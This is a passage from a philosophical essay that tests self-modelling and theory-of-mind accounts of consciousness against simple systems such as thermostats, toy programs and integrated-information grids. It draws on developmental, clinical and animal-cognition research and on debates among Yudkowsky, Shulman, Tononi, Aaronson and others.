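The claim about embarrassment is right because someone who is embarrassed thinks that other people have seen her in an unflattering light, so the emotion is partly about what other people think. The pain of a burned hand, however, is about the hand. Hunger seems a better comparison for pain, since a baby can be hungry without having the concept of hunger. To defend the analogy, ersatz would have to show that every experience, including the taste of salt and the sight of a white wall, is partly about other minds.

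The example of discomfort raises a further problem, because discomfort, as people ordinarily understand it, is itself an experience. If we remove the social dimension from embarrassment, a feeling remains, which should be impossible according to the theory. If ersatz replies that discomfort without theory of mind would not feel like anything, the analogy assumes the conclusion it was meant to support.

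### A program that represents a false belief

Developmental psychologists often test children's theory of mind with a story about two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the ball when she returns. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish where the ball is from where Sally thinks it is.

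A very short program can pass this test. Suppose a robot with a camera watches the room, and all the containers have lids, so only someone who sees the ball go into a container knows where it is. Sally can also watch through a window, but she can't see the robot from there. The program's first three lines run each time the camera shows the ball going into a container.

1. Set R to that container.
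2. If Sally is in the room or at the window, set S to that container.
3. If Sally is in the room, set SR to that container.
4. If someone asks where Sally will look, print S.
5. To fetch the ball, go to R. If the aim is to hide from Sally what the camera saw, go to SR instead.

R records where the robot takes the ball to be, S where Sally takes it to be, and SR where Sally expects the robot to look.

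| Event | R | S | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the ball in the basket and leaves | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves it to the box | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves it to a drawer while Sally watches through the window | Drawer | Drawer | Basket |

After Anne's first move, the program correctly answers "basket". After her second move, it also has a model of how Sally sees the robot. Sally doesn't know that the robot was watching, so she expects it to look in the basket. If the robot aims to conceal what it knows, it goes to the basket, as it would if it had seen nothing. Like the boys who went fishing, it keeps what it knows separate from the version of events it can present in public.

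Someone could object that S records only where Sally last saw the ball go, not what she believes. The same objection applies to many simple representations. S does fairly well by the standards of use and error, because the program uses it as a stand-in for Sally's belief when predicting what she will do, and it can be wrong. For example, if Anne telephones Sally and tells her about the move, S will be out of date. But the program doesn't represent the fact that people infer, forget or want things, and a theorist could reasonably require it to.

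In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict what many simulated agents, with different goals and fields of vision, would do in small grid-like mazes. In one test, the researchers moved objects when an agent couldn't see them. The network learned to predict that the agent would act on its outdated information, even though nobody had programmed in a rule about false beliefs. The network was much more flexible than the five lines above, but hardly anyone would say that predicting movements in a maze had made it conscious.

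The network modelled other agents but did not need to model itself. Graziano's theory describes one mechanism for modelling both oneself and others, and a small program can have that too. The lamp-watching program with its five-line attention schema works out which lamp it is attending to by comparing the number in its memory with the brightness of each lamp. Suppose a second computer watches the same lamps and displays its memory on a screen. If the left lamp's brightness is 3, the right lamp's is 7 and the screen shows 3, the first computer needs only one extra line of code to apply its existing comparison to the second and identify the left lamp as the one the second is attending to.

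A defender can answer that the robot and the lamp-watcher have only a crude theory of mind. But the social requirement was meant to avoid an arbitrary threshold of complexity. If the theorist has to add that the social reasoning must be rich enough, they again face the specificity problem of how closely a system has to resemble a human being.

### Why a necessary condition does not answer the objection

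According to the social self-model theory, theory of mind is necessary for consciousness, but consciousness may also require other things, such as a global workspace. The robot is therefore not a counterexample to the theory. For the same reason, the theory does not answer the rock objection, which is against the claim that a self-model is sufficient for consciousness.

Adding a necessary condition to a claim of sufficiency in fact makes things worse for the self-modelling theorist. Let K stand for having a self-model, N for having theory of mind and C for being conscious. Suppose a theorist accepts both of these claims:

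Sufficiency: ∀x(Kx → Cx)

Necessity: ∀x(Cx → Nx)

Together these claims entail that everything with a self-model has theory of mind. The self-correcting thermostat has a self-model, at least by the standards of use and error, but it does not have theory of mind. So the theorist has to give up one of the claims. If theory of mind is necessary for consciousness, the thermostat is not conscious, and the critic has an independent argument for the verdict premise.

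To answer the objection, the theorist must replace the sufficiency claim with a new one:

∀x((Kx ∧ Nx) → Cx)

The thermostat is no longer a counterexample to the theory, but the robot, another trivial system, is one if R and SR count as a self-model and S counts as theory of mind. Like a richer self-model, the new condition doesn't help against the version of the objection in which a rock runs a program.

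Yudkowsky's position is harder to classify. In the passages Jemist quotes, he seems to say that enough self-modelling is sufficient for consciousness, and Jemist interprets him as saying that it is both necessary and sufficient. A commenter answers, "Necessary, not sufficient", and doubts that Yudkowsky has ever described a sufficient condition. If the commenter is right, the rock objection does not apply to Yudkowsky, but readers can then use his published view only to rule out machines without reflectivity, not to identify which machines would be conscious.

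### Young children and autistic people

Most children fail the Sally-Anne test until they are about four. If passing it were necessary for consciousness, a three-year-old who failed it would feel nothing, even while crying over a grazed knee and explaining where it hurt.

Defenders can reply that the test is too hard, because it also requires a child to follow a story and resist pointing to the ball's real location. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds by measuring how long they looked at an actor. The infants looked longer when she reached for a toy where it really was, although she had not seen it move there, as if they expected her to act on her false belief. Later attempts to repeat results of this kind have had mixed success. Even if the finding is correct, a social theorist still has to decide whether younger infants are conscious.

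There is some evidence that infants are conscious. In 2013 Sid Kouider and colleagues showed infants faces for a fraction of a second and recorded the electrical activity of their brains. In adults, a late response tends to appear when people report seeing an image and not when they miss it. Kouider's team found a similar response at 5, 12 and 15 months, though slower and weaker in the youngest group. The response might mean something different in infants, who cannot report what they see. But infants develop it much too early for it to depend on the ability to pass the Sally test.

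Yudkowsky accepts the consequence for newborn babies. Jemist quotes him as writing that he would be "truly shocked" to find them sentient. He would still be very averse to causing a newborn pain, because it might do harm later, once the child is sentient. Most people would sooner give up a theory than accept that newborns feel nothing, but a theorist with strong independent evidence could ask them to reconsider.

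Research on autism shows how risky it is to infer a lack of experience from a failed test. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally test to 20 autistic children, and 16 of them failed. Most of the typically developing children and the children with Down's syndrome passed, although both groups had lower mental ages on average. The autistic children correctly answered questions about where the ball was and where it had been at the start, so they had seen and remembered what happened. If a theory made passing the test a requirement for experience, it would imply that the 16 children who failed did not experience what they saw.

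Many autistic people pass the Sally-Anne test, especially those with good language skills, and psychologists dispute whether autism involves a general lack of theory of mind. So autistic people are not a clear example of people who lack it. But their experiences clearly show why passing a particular test cannot be the criterion for consciousness. Many have described intense sensory experiences, such as pain from sounds that other people hardly notice, and nobody has found that the intensity depends on how well a person does on the test.

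Language affects the results in other groups too. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas described deaf adults in Nicaragua who had been among the first to use a new sign language. Many of them did poorly on a false-belief test that used pictures, and improved about two years later, after learning more signs for mental states. It is very unlikely that they first began to have experiences during those two years.

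Someone asked Bensinger whether his view implied that profoundly autistic people, or children who grow up without language, cannot feel pain. He answered that his claim is about evolution, not individual development. Language may have caused humans to evolve consciousness, but a person who never learns to speak could still inherit it. The reply is coherent and protects the theory from most of the human evidence, but it gives up the idea that language or social reasoning is part of what makes a creature conscious. Instead, the evolved mechanism would make a creature conscious, and Bensinger describes that mechanism as complicated and not yet understood by anyone.

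### Attention to self and others in the brain

Some of the best evidence for a link between social reasoning and awareness comes from Graziano's laboratory. In a 2014 study led by Yin Kelly, his team asked volunteers in a brain scanner to judge whether a cartoon face was aware of an object beside it. The task activated parts of the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. The researchers then briefly disrupted those sites with a magnetic pulse, which affected how well the volunteers detected images on a screen. Pulses to nearby sites that had not been active in the social task had no significant effect.

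In 2021 Arvid Guterstam, Graziano and colleagues gave volunteers short stories in which either the reader or another person paid attention to something, either by choice or because it caught their attention. The researchers could tell above chance which kind of attention a story described from activity in the left temporoparietal junction. This suggests that the region represents how attention works and not just where someone is looking.

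These results fit Graziano's claim that people use overlapping machinery for themselves and others, but the overlap is partial and there are other explanations. The temporoparietal junction also helps redirect attention, so a magnetic pulse there might disturb attention itself rather than the brain's model of it. The stories tested what people understand about attention, which may differ from what happens when they see an apple.

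Even if awareness and social reasoning used all the same brain machinery, that would not make social reasoning necessary for awareness, because the machinery could be used for one without the other. Patients with brain damage provide a more direct test. In 2004 Dana Samson and colleagues studied three people with damage to the left temporoparietal junction who had trouble working out other people's false beliefs. The patients were awake, followed the experiment and responded to what they saw. If reasoning about false beliefs were necessary for experience, they should have lost both together. Graziano can explain such cases by saying that the damage affected one use of the machinery and left another intact. Someone who thinks that experience depends on representing other people's beliefs can't give this explanation.

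### Other animals

Social theories exclude most animals if they set a high standard for theory of mind. According to ersatz, a dog has no theory of mind, so people project onto it an inner witness that it "definitely doesn't have". Something is going on in the dog's brain, but it can't be what people conceive of as consciousness.

The claim about dogs is less certain. In experiments that Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported in 2013, dogs took more forbidden food when it was in the dark than when it was lit and a person could see it. The dogs may have understood something about what the person could see, or learned that taking food in the light gets them into trouble. Great apes do better. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films in which an actor had a false belief about where something was, and the apes tended to look where the actor was about to search by mistake.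 If theory of mind includes any sensitivity to what others can see, the robot that watches Sally has it and dogs may too, but if it requires an explicit understanding of belief, many three-year-olds lack it.

Researchers who study animal consciousness generally don't treat social reasoning as a requirement. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, signed by dozens of scientists and philosophers in April 2024, states that attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds has strong scientific support. It also describes a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. Birch (2024), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, says that animal consciousness is far less controversial among scientists than it used to be. A declaration is evidence of what experts think but can't refute a theory by itself,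 and the signatories rely largely on behaviour that a social theorist would interpret as unconscious. The theorist still has to explain why behaviour that accompanies experience in people, such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid pain, would occur without it in a bird.

The mirror test is supposed to measure something closer to a self-model. An experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal can see it only in a mirror, and the animal passes if it uses the mirror to investigate the mark. Chimpanzees sometimes pass. Soares, describing Yudkowsky's view in the comments on Jemist's post, calls the test a decent proxy for at least one of the things a conscious algorithm has to do.

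In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, could pass as well. Three of the four fish that completed the test scraped a brown mark on their throats after seeing it in a mirror. They did not scrape transparent marks, or coloured marks when there was no mirror. Critics pointed out that the mark looked like a parasite, which these fish are inclined to remove. A commenter on Jemist's post thinks this should not undermine the result. He suggests that some animals may fail because they don't care about the mark, whereas cleaner wrasse do.

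If the fish recognised themselves, they passed a test that human infants usually fail until about 18 months. That would be a problem for anyone who used the mirror test to argue that chickens and newborn babies are not conscious. But passing shows only that an animal connects an image with its own body. It might do so by noticing that the image moves whenever the animal moves, and an engineer could program a robot to make the same comparison. The animal doesn't need to know anything about what others believe.

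Other experiments suggest that animals can respond to their own internal states without thinking about anyone else's. The same commenter describes a study in which pigs had to press levers in one pattern after taking a drug that made them anxious and in another when they were calm. The pigs later used the "anxious" pattern in situations that made them anxious without the drug. The commenter admits that the pigs may have been detecting a racing heart instead of anxiety itself. Either way, they were using information about themselves in a task that involved no other mind.

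Social life may also affect how much an animal suffers without determining whether it suffers. Bensinger quotes a hypothesis from the neuroscientist Barbara Finlay and her colleagues that pain became more intense in humans because people who showed pain could expect help. They give the example of childbirth, during which human mothers benefit from assistance. But they explicitly do not claim that other animals feel no pain, and they think animals would feel as much as they need to escape injury and rest while they heal.

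### Shulman's reply to Yudkowsky

Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed these questions with Yudkowsky, objects to restricting moral value to processes that someone reflects on. Pleasure can shape behaviour even when the person never notices it. He imagines that sleeping in a particular place strongly rewards his brain without his being aware of it, and that he comes to want to sleep there and to keep wanting it. He would not call the desire a mistake just because he was unaware of the reward. He suggests that the perception and learning that guide action may be what matters, rather than people's thoughts about them.

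Tomasik illustrates the idea with an invented case. A man learns to distract himself from pain and holds his hand in a flame for 15 seconds to impress his friends. He tells them that he felt nothing. The next day they ask him to repeat the trick, and he can't bring himself to do it. He reported no pain, but his brain has learned to avoid the flame as if he had felt it. Yudkowsky could answer that nothing bad happened until the second day, when the man noticed his reluctance. Shulman argues that we need a reason to trust the man's report more than his avoidance of the flame.

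The objection concerns what matters morally, so it does not directly show that rewards feel like anything when the subject does not reflect on them. Someone could hold that thwarting a desire is bad even if nobody feels it. But the objection does weaken one motive for Yudkowsky's view. People reflect on a pain when they imagine it, so reflection may seem essential only because of how they examined the question.

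If reward and learning matter without reflection, however, very simple machines may matter as well. A program can keep an estimate v of how good each of two buttons is, update it after every press, and choose the button with the higher estimate:

new v = old v + 0.1 × (reward − old v)

This is reinforcement learning in almost its simplest form, and it involves neither a self-model nor other minds. Tomasik (2014) accepts in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that programs which learn from reward already have "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance". For anyone who finds this absurd, the two-button program is as much a problem for a theory based on reward as the thermostat is for a theory based on self-models.

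In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin distinguishes what makes a system conscious from what makes a conscious experience feel good or bad, two questions that the example conflates. His initial idea about the second is that such experiences represent things as good or bad, as things to obtain or avoid, and he asks which features a state needs to do this. Even if the number v had those features, that would settle only the second question. Shulman could agree and say that an unreflected reward matters when it occurs in a creature that is conscious for some other reason.

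## Whether the trivial systems are really unconscious

A self-modelling theorist can deny the verdict premise and accept that the self-correcting thermostat is conscious, just as Tomasik accepts that the two-button program matters a little. Whether this is reasonable depends on what reason we have to think the thermostat is unconscious.

### The evidence about rocks and thermostats

People mostly attribute consciousness to things that resemble them. Tononi and Koch (2015) observe that we grant it to those who can tell us what they feel, or who look and behave more or less as we do, and that we are less confident about infants and patients with severe brain injuries. A rock has no behaviour and no nervous system, so it barely resembles a person.

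This explains why the verdict seems obvious, but having no reason to think a rock is conscious is different from having a reason to think it isn't. Schwitzgebel argues in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) that aliens who built cities and used complex languages would probably be conscious, because humans would otherwise be suspiciously special among sophisticated species. This argument supports attributing consciousness to sophisticated creatures, but not denying it to simple ones.

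A critic could instead appeal to simplicity, since we can explain everything a rock does without supposing that it has experiences. That justifies starting with a low probability that the rock is conscious, but not certainty that it isn't, because explaining behaviour isn't people's main reason for believing in their own experiences, as Pećnjak pointed out in his reply to Rey.

Each of us observes consciousness directly in only one case. A reader's comment on Aaronson's 2014 blog post *Giulio Tononi and Me* compares our position to that of people who can feel heat in only one object, an electric kettle. They notice that the kettle is hot only when it is plugged in and switched on, and conclude that a frying pan, which has no wire or switch, can never be hot. Their rule works for kettles and fairly well for similar appliances, but it is wrong about heat in general.

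Aaronson agreed, but answered that heat should be compared with the observable correlates of consciousness, such as intelligence, rather than with consciousness itself. We can observe that a rock shows no intelligence. But the verdict premise is about whether the rock has experiences, so the kettle remains a problem for anyone who claims to know that the rock has none.

Graziano's theory gives another reason for caution. If the brain attributes awareness to other creatures in order to predict what they will do, it has little use for attributing it to stones. It also makes mistakes. People readily see awareness in a cartoon face, which has none, and they could presumably miss it in something that is aware.

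### Whether a firm judgement can refute a theory

Shevlin thinks that people who accept that a simple robot is conscious may misunderstand what a theory of consciousness is for. In *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, he follows David Lewis in suggesting that a theory should systematise people's existing beliefs about which things are conscious. Such a theory can help with unclear cases, but it becomes less attractive the more it conflicts with firm judgements. Shevlin admits that this view is contentious. He also notes that "conscious" is a thick concept, one that evaluates as well as describes. People can easily accept that a simple robot has a memory, but if they call it conscious, many will feel they owe it some moral concern.

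In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, Aaronson defends firm judgements about what is conscious with the example of a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. People would reject the thermometer, because part of what they mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. The comparable judgements about consciousness include that awake people are conscious and rocks are not. Aaronson says that agreement with such cases is basically the only test available for a theory of consciousness, since nobody can measure consciousness independently.

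Tononi replied that people once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. According to the blog Conscious Entities (2016), the physicist Luboš Motl objected similarly that a theory is pointless if Aaronson's intuition is the test. Aaronson answered that surprising theories in physics still had to give sensible results in familiar cases. Quantum mechanics, for example, agrees with classical physics wherever quantum effects are negligible.

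Theories sometimes overturn judgments about familiar cases. English speakers once counted whales as fish, but biologists changed this because grouping whales with mammals explained their lungs, milk and ancestry. A theory of consciousness could similarly correct our judgment about thermostats if it had enough independent support, but that support would have to concern thermostats, or at least systems unlike people.

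We can state the conflict in terms of probability. If a theory T implies that the thermostat is conscious, the thermostat is conscious in every situation in which T is true. Therefore:

P(T) ≤ P(the thermostat is conscious)

Someone who is 99% sure that the thermostat has no experiences can give T a probability of at most 1%, and someone who is 20% confident in T must think there is at least a 20% chance that the thermostat is conscious. The inequality doesn't determine which judgement to revise. But experiments on people mainly support T as a claim about people, and T implies something about thermostats only if it applies to every system. Someone who holds both judgements should therefore usually lower their confidence in the unrestricted theory first.

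### Tononi's conscious grid

Integrated information theory is the best-known case in which a theorist accepted the strange result. The theory measures consciousness by Φ (phi), roughly the information that a system's parts exchange and that isn't in the parts separately. In Aaronson's simplified version, we divide the system into parts A and B. We set A at random while holding B fixed, and measure how uncertain B's next state becomes. Then we swap the roles of A and B, and add the two results. Φ is the total for the division with the weakest connection after adjusting for the sizes of the parts.

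Suppose a system has two registers, x and y, each holding a number from 0 to 4. At every step they change by this rule, with numbers above 4 starting again from 0:

new x = x + y

new y = x + 2y

If y is fixed and x is random, the new y is equally likely to be any of the five numbers, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The same is true in the other direction, so Φ is about 4.64 bits.

Aaronson used a much larger system of the same kind, with n registers that each hold one of p values. With a suitable rule, Φ = (n/2) log₂ p, which is half of all the information the system can hold. He estimates that if n were about 10¹⁴, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for the human brain. The system would only multiply a list of numbers by a fixed table, much as a DVD player does when it corrects errors. Aaronson objected that the theory makes such a system more conscious than a person, with no upper limit.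 He could have accepted that it was slightly conscious.

A real circuit could not easily connect every register to every other, so Aaronson also described expander graphs. In these networks, each logic gate has only a few connections, but separating any large group of gates from the rest means cutting many connections. Tononi accepted that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that a flat square grid would be too. Cutting a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates in half breaks 1,000 connections, whereas cutting a line of a million gates breaks only one. Φ therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates in a grid but stays tiny in a line, and the theory counts the line as unconscious.

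Tononi argued that we should judge the theory by the facts it explains. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex about 16 billion, yet the cerebellum matters much less to a person's consciousness. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum had no consciousness of its own. If we can count the cerebellum's unconsciousness as evidence for the theory, we should be able to count the grid's unconsciousness as evidence against it.

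One of Aaronson's readers replied that the two cases differ, because a patient without a cerebellum can still tell us about her experiences, so we have evidence that the cerebellum wasn't contributing to them. This is a good defence of the theory as an account of which brain regions contribute to a person's consciousness, but it doesn't help with the grid, because a grid can't report experiences and no person's experience depends on it.

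Tononi also appealed to the experience of looking at a blank wall, which contains many points with definite distances and directions between them. He argued that some physical structure must specify these relations, and that a grid does. Aaronson first ridiculed this as though Tononi had inferred that the wall was conscious, but later apologised in *Integrated Information Theory* for suggesting that Tononi or Koch would argue that way. His better objection was that a rope also looks structured, with some points to the left of others, but the theory denies consciousness to a line of gates.

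Self-modelling theorists who accept that the five-line program is conscious because of its self-model can't simply borrow Tononi's answer. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle quoted the claim that even a photodiode, a simple light detector, is "not completely unconscious". But according to Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, heaps of sand are not conscious, and a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it simulated a whole human brain. The five-line program would therefore have practically no consciousness, however well it modelled itself.

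### Consciousness in degrees

Tomasik argues that self-reflection has no natural lower limit. On Reducing Suffering, he describes someone who sees a shadowy figure in the dark. Before she thinks "I'm scared", part of her brain has sent an alarm signal, which we could call a simple judgement. A single nerve cell that responds to damaged tissue could be making an even simpler one. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown object to a related view of awareness because it would make every brain state conscious. Tomasik replies "Exactly!" and accepts that consequence.

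If consciousness comes in degrees, the claim that trivial systems are unconscious is easier to deny. A critic who is sure that the thermostat isn't conscious may only be sure that it isn't noticeably conscious. People have no practice telling a billionth of a person's consciousness from none, so intuition is poor evidence against such a small amount.

However, a property that comes in degrees need not be present in everything. A radio can be loud or quiet, but it will probably be silent if we remove half its circuits. Conscious Entities (2014) compares Koch's view to a dimmer switch, which has a definite "off" as well as degrees of brightness. The post suggests that a gradual beginning is easier to imagine, and gives the example of a series that runs from *Pride and Prejudice* through short stories, recipe books and scribble to the cracks on a wall. The series seems to have no sharp boundary,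 but few people would say that the cracks are a novel to a very small degree. Consciousness could likewise fade out before we reach the thermostat.

It is also unclear what a thermostat would have less of if it were less conscious than a person. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises this question about Tononi's grid. More consciousness might mean more experiences, more intense ones, more information in each, or better access to that information. A thermostat's self-model contains less information than a person's, but this wouldn't show that anything the thermostat felt was faint, because a person's worst pain may also contain very little information.

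Graziano rejects the idea that dim sparks of awareness exist everywhere and grow brighter when linked, although his theory allows for very simple attention schemas. According to the summary of his view in Conscious Entities' *phlegm theory* (2016), the idea explains nothing because it leaves each spark as mysterious as the consciousness we wanted to explain.

### Joining small networks

If small networks are conscious, we also have to say what happens to their consciousness when someone connects them. Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate three-neuron networks, each slightly conscious. Connecting them might merge the two consciousnesses or leave them separate, or it might create new groups of neurons, each with its own consciousness.

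If the last possibility holds and every group of two or more interconnected neurons is conscious, the number of subjects grows quickly. A network of three fully connected neurons contains three pairs and one trio, so two such networks contain eight groups. Connecting all six neurons to one another raises the number to 2⁶ − 6 − 1 = 57. Herzog and colleagues ask why a human brain, which contains vastly more such groups, should have the single consciousness that people seem to have.

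Tononi's theory doesn't allow conscious systems to overlap, so among groups that share parts, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. This gives a definite number of subjects, but it has an odd consequence. If we gradually strengthened the connections between the two networks, at some point the group of six would have a higher Φ than either group of three. One subject would then replace two, although the wiring had hardly changed.

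A self-modelling theorist can count self-models instead. Two thermostats that exchange temperature readings but each estimate their own drift have two self-models, and would be two subjects. The answer is less clear for a data centre in which each of 10,000 computers monitors itself and another program monitors them all. If every self-model brings a subject, the centre has 10,001 subjects.

These are real difficulties for anyone who accepts tiny consciousnesses, but they aren't evidence that the small networks are unconscious. If surgeons gradually connected the brains of two people, we wouldn't know when two subjects became one, but nobody would conclude that the two people had never been conscious.

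### When small weights add up

Shevlin's point about moral concern suggests a problem with accepting the result. Even if each simple system matters very little, there may be a great many of them. The following example, in which all the moral numbers are invented, shows how small each system's moral weight would have to be.

Suppose an engineer can prevent either one bad hour for 1,000 people or one bad hour for 10 billion self-correcting thermostats, where a bad hour for a thermostat is one in which it tries to correct its sensor and fails. Let w be the weight of a thermostat's bad hour, with a person's counting as 1. The thermostats outweigh the people if:

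10¹⁰ × w > 1,000, or w > 10⁻⁷

For the thermostats to count for less than 1% of what is at stake for the people, 10¹⁰ × w must be below 10, so w must be below 10⁻⁹, or one billionth.

We can't distinguish weights this small by intuition, so we would need a rule. The first two rules in the table compare the thermostat, counted as ten parts, with the cerebellum and cortex, which together have 85 billion neurons by Tononi's figures.

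| Invented rule | Weight of one thermostat | Number of people equal to 10 billion thermostats |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the number of parts | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1.2 |
| Proportional to the square root of that number | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | About 108,000 |
| A 1% chance that it matters, with a weight of 10⁻⁴ if it does | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 |

The first rule makes the thermostats almost irrelevant, but under the others, the engineer should help the thermostats first. However small a positive weight each system gets, enough systems would together outweigh a given number of people. If each thermostat counted one billionth as much as a person, 10¹⁸ thermostats would matter as much as a billion people.

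An inconveniently large total isn't evidence that w is zero, because whether a thermostat can suffer doesn't depend on how many thermostats there are. A better reply is that consciousness may not be enough for moral weight. When a reader asked whether Tononi would rather see someone destroy a grid or a living cerebellum, another answered that a grid that experiences only space can't suffer. Similarly, a thermostat might be conscious of its drift without minding it. We also don't know what would be good for a thermostat. If a failed correction were as likely to feel pleasant as unpleasant, the engineer would have no reason to prevent it, however large the total weight.

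### If experience is an illusion

Illusionists agree that a rock lacks phenomenal consciousness as people ordinarily conceive of it, but they find this uninteresting because they think people lack it too. In their view, people have a self-model that leads them to judge that they are conscious in this sense.

The rock objection then needs new premises. Under the theory, any system with a self-model of kind K represents itself as having inner experiences. The critic has to find a trivial system that has such a self-model but doesn't represent itself in this way, which we can check by examining the system. The five-line program, for example, models its attention but doesn't describe itself as having an experience. If K means any model of attention, the program is a counterexample. An illusionist can respond by working out what the program lacks and revising K, without relying on anyone's intuition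 about what it feels.

This is an advantage, but it doesn't settle which systems deserve concern. In his 2017 report, Muehlhauser assumes that illusionism is true and that consciousness has no sharp boundary, but he still asks which animals are conscious. He thinks that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be, though he admits that his probabilities are hard to justify. An illusionist who says that a dog matters and a thermostat doesn't has to explain which similarities to humans are important, and can't settle that by inspecting the dog and the thermostat.

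### If there is no fact of the matter

Peter Carruthers argues in his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds* that for many animals there is no fact about whether they are phenomenally conscious. He once defended a higher-order theory but now accepts a global workspace theory of human consciousness. Other animals have mechanisms that resemble the human workspace in some respects but not others. He thinks people form the concept of phenomenal consciousness from their own case, and that this concept doesn't determine how much resemblance is enough. He also believes that no further property is present in some of these animals and absent from others, so he concludes that there is nothing left to discover once we know how their minds work.

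The same reasoning applies to self-models. A rock has nothing like a human self-model, so the claim that it is unconscious could still be definitely true. For the self-correcting thermostat, that claim might be neither true nor false. The critic then couldn't use the thermostat to refute a theory, but the theorist couldn't claim that every system with a self-model is conscious either.

Carruthers's view holds only if there is no further property, which many people will find hard to believe of a crab in boiling water. The view meets the same resistance as the claim that consciousness has borderline cases.

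### Theories of human consciousness only

The other way to keep a theory is to limit it to human beings. With H for being human, the sufficiency claim becomes:

∀x((Hx ∧ Kx) → Cx)

If a self-modelling theory accepts that a thermostat is conscious, the thermostat is no longer a counterexample to it. Shevlin objects that such a theory no longer tells us what consciousness is, and that it leaves out whatever people have and simple robots lack.

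But this may be all that the evidence supports. In a July 2025 post, Schwitzgebel points out that if a feature X accompanies consciousness in humans, it does so in creatures that also have other features. Humans have bodies, metabolisms, drives and an evolutionary history, and researchers can't remove these one at a time to see which are necessary. A discovery about X in humans therefore leaves open whether X is enough for consciousness in a creature that lacks one of them. Similarly, someone who had never left the Earth's atmosphere could reliably light matches by striking them without learning that they also need oxygen.

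Some theorists can't accept the limit. McDermott claims that phenomenal consciousness is identical to reliance on a certain kind of self-model, and an identity has to hold in every system. If a simple robot relied on that kind of self-model and wasn't conscious, the claim would be false. The limit does suit researchers who treat a self-model as a sign of consciousness in people, or as part of its cause.

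A theory about humans alone also doesn't apply to other animals, and most people want a theory that covers dogs. A theorist could extend it to creatures that share A, B, C and D with us, but would then have to decide which of these features matter.

Shevlin's "whole system" proposal settles that decision in advance by judging systems on broad capacities such as general intelligence. The result needn't match every intuition, because formalising people's judgements may reveal contradictions that someone has to resolve.

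The proposal would exclude the thermostat and the five-line program, but only because the theorist had built that verdict into the criterion, so it gives us no new evidence about whether the verdict is true. It also assumes that intelligence and consciousness go together, which is doubtful for newborn babies, who can do very little. Intelligent behaviour may also suggest consciousness where there is none. Schwitzgebel argues that clever engineering could get an unconscious machine through any reasonable test of humanlike conversation, and he recommends looking at a system's internal architecture and design history. A self-model is part of that architecture, so a theorist who takes his advice would again have to decide how much self-modelling is enough.
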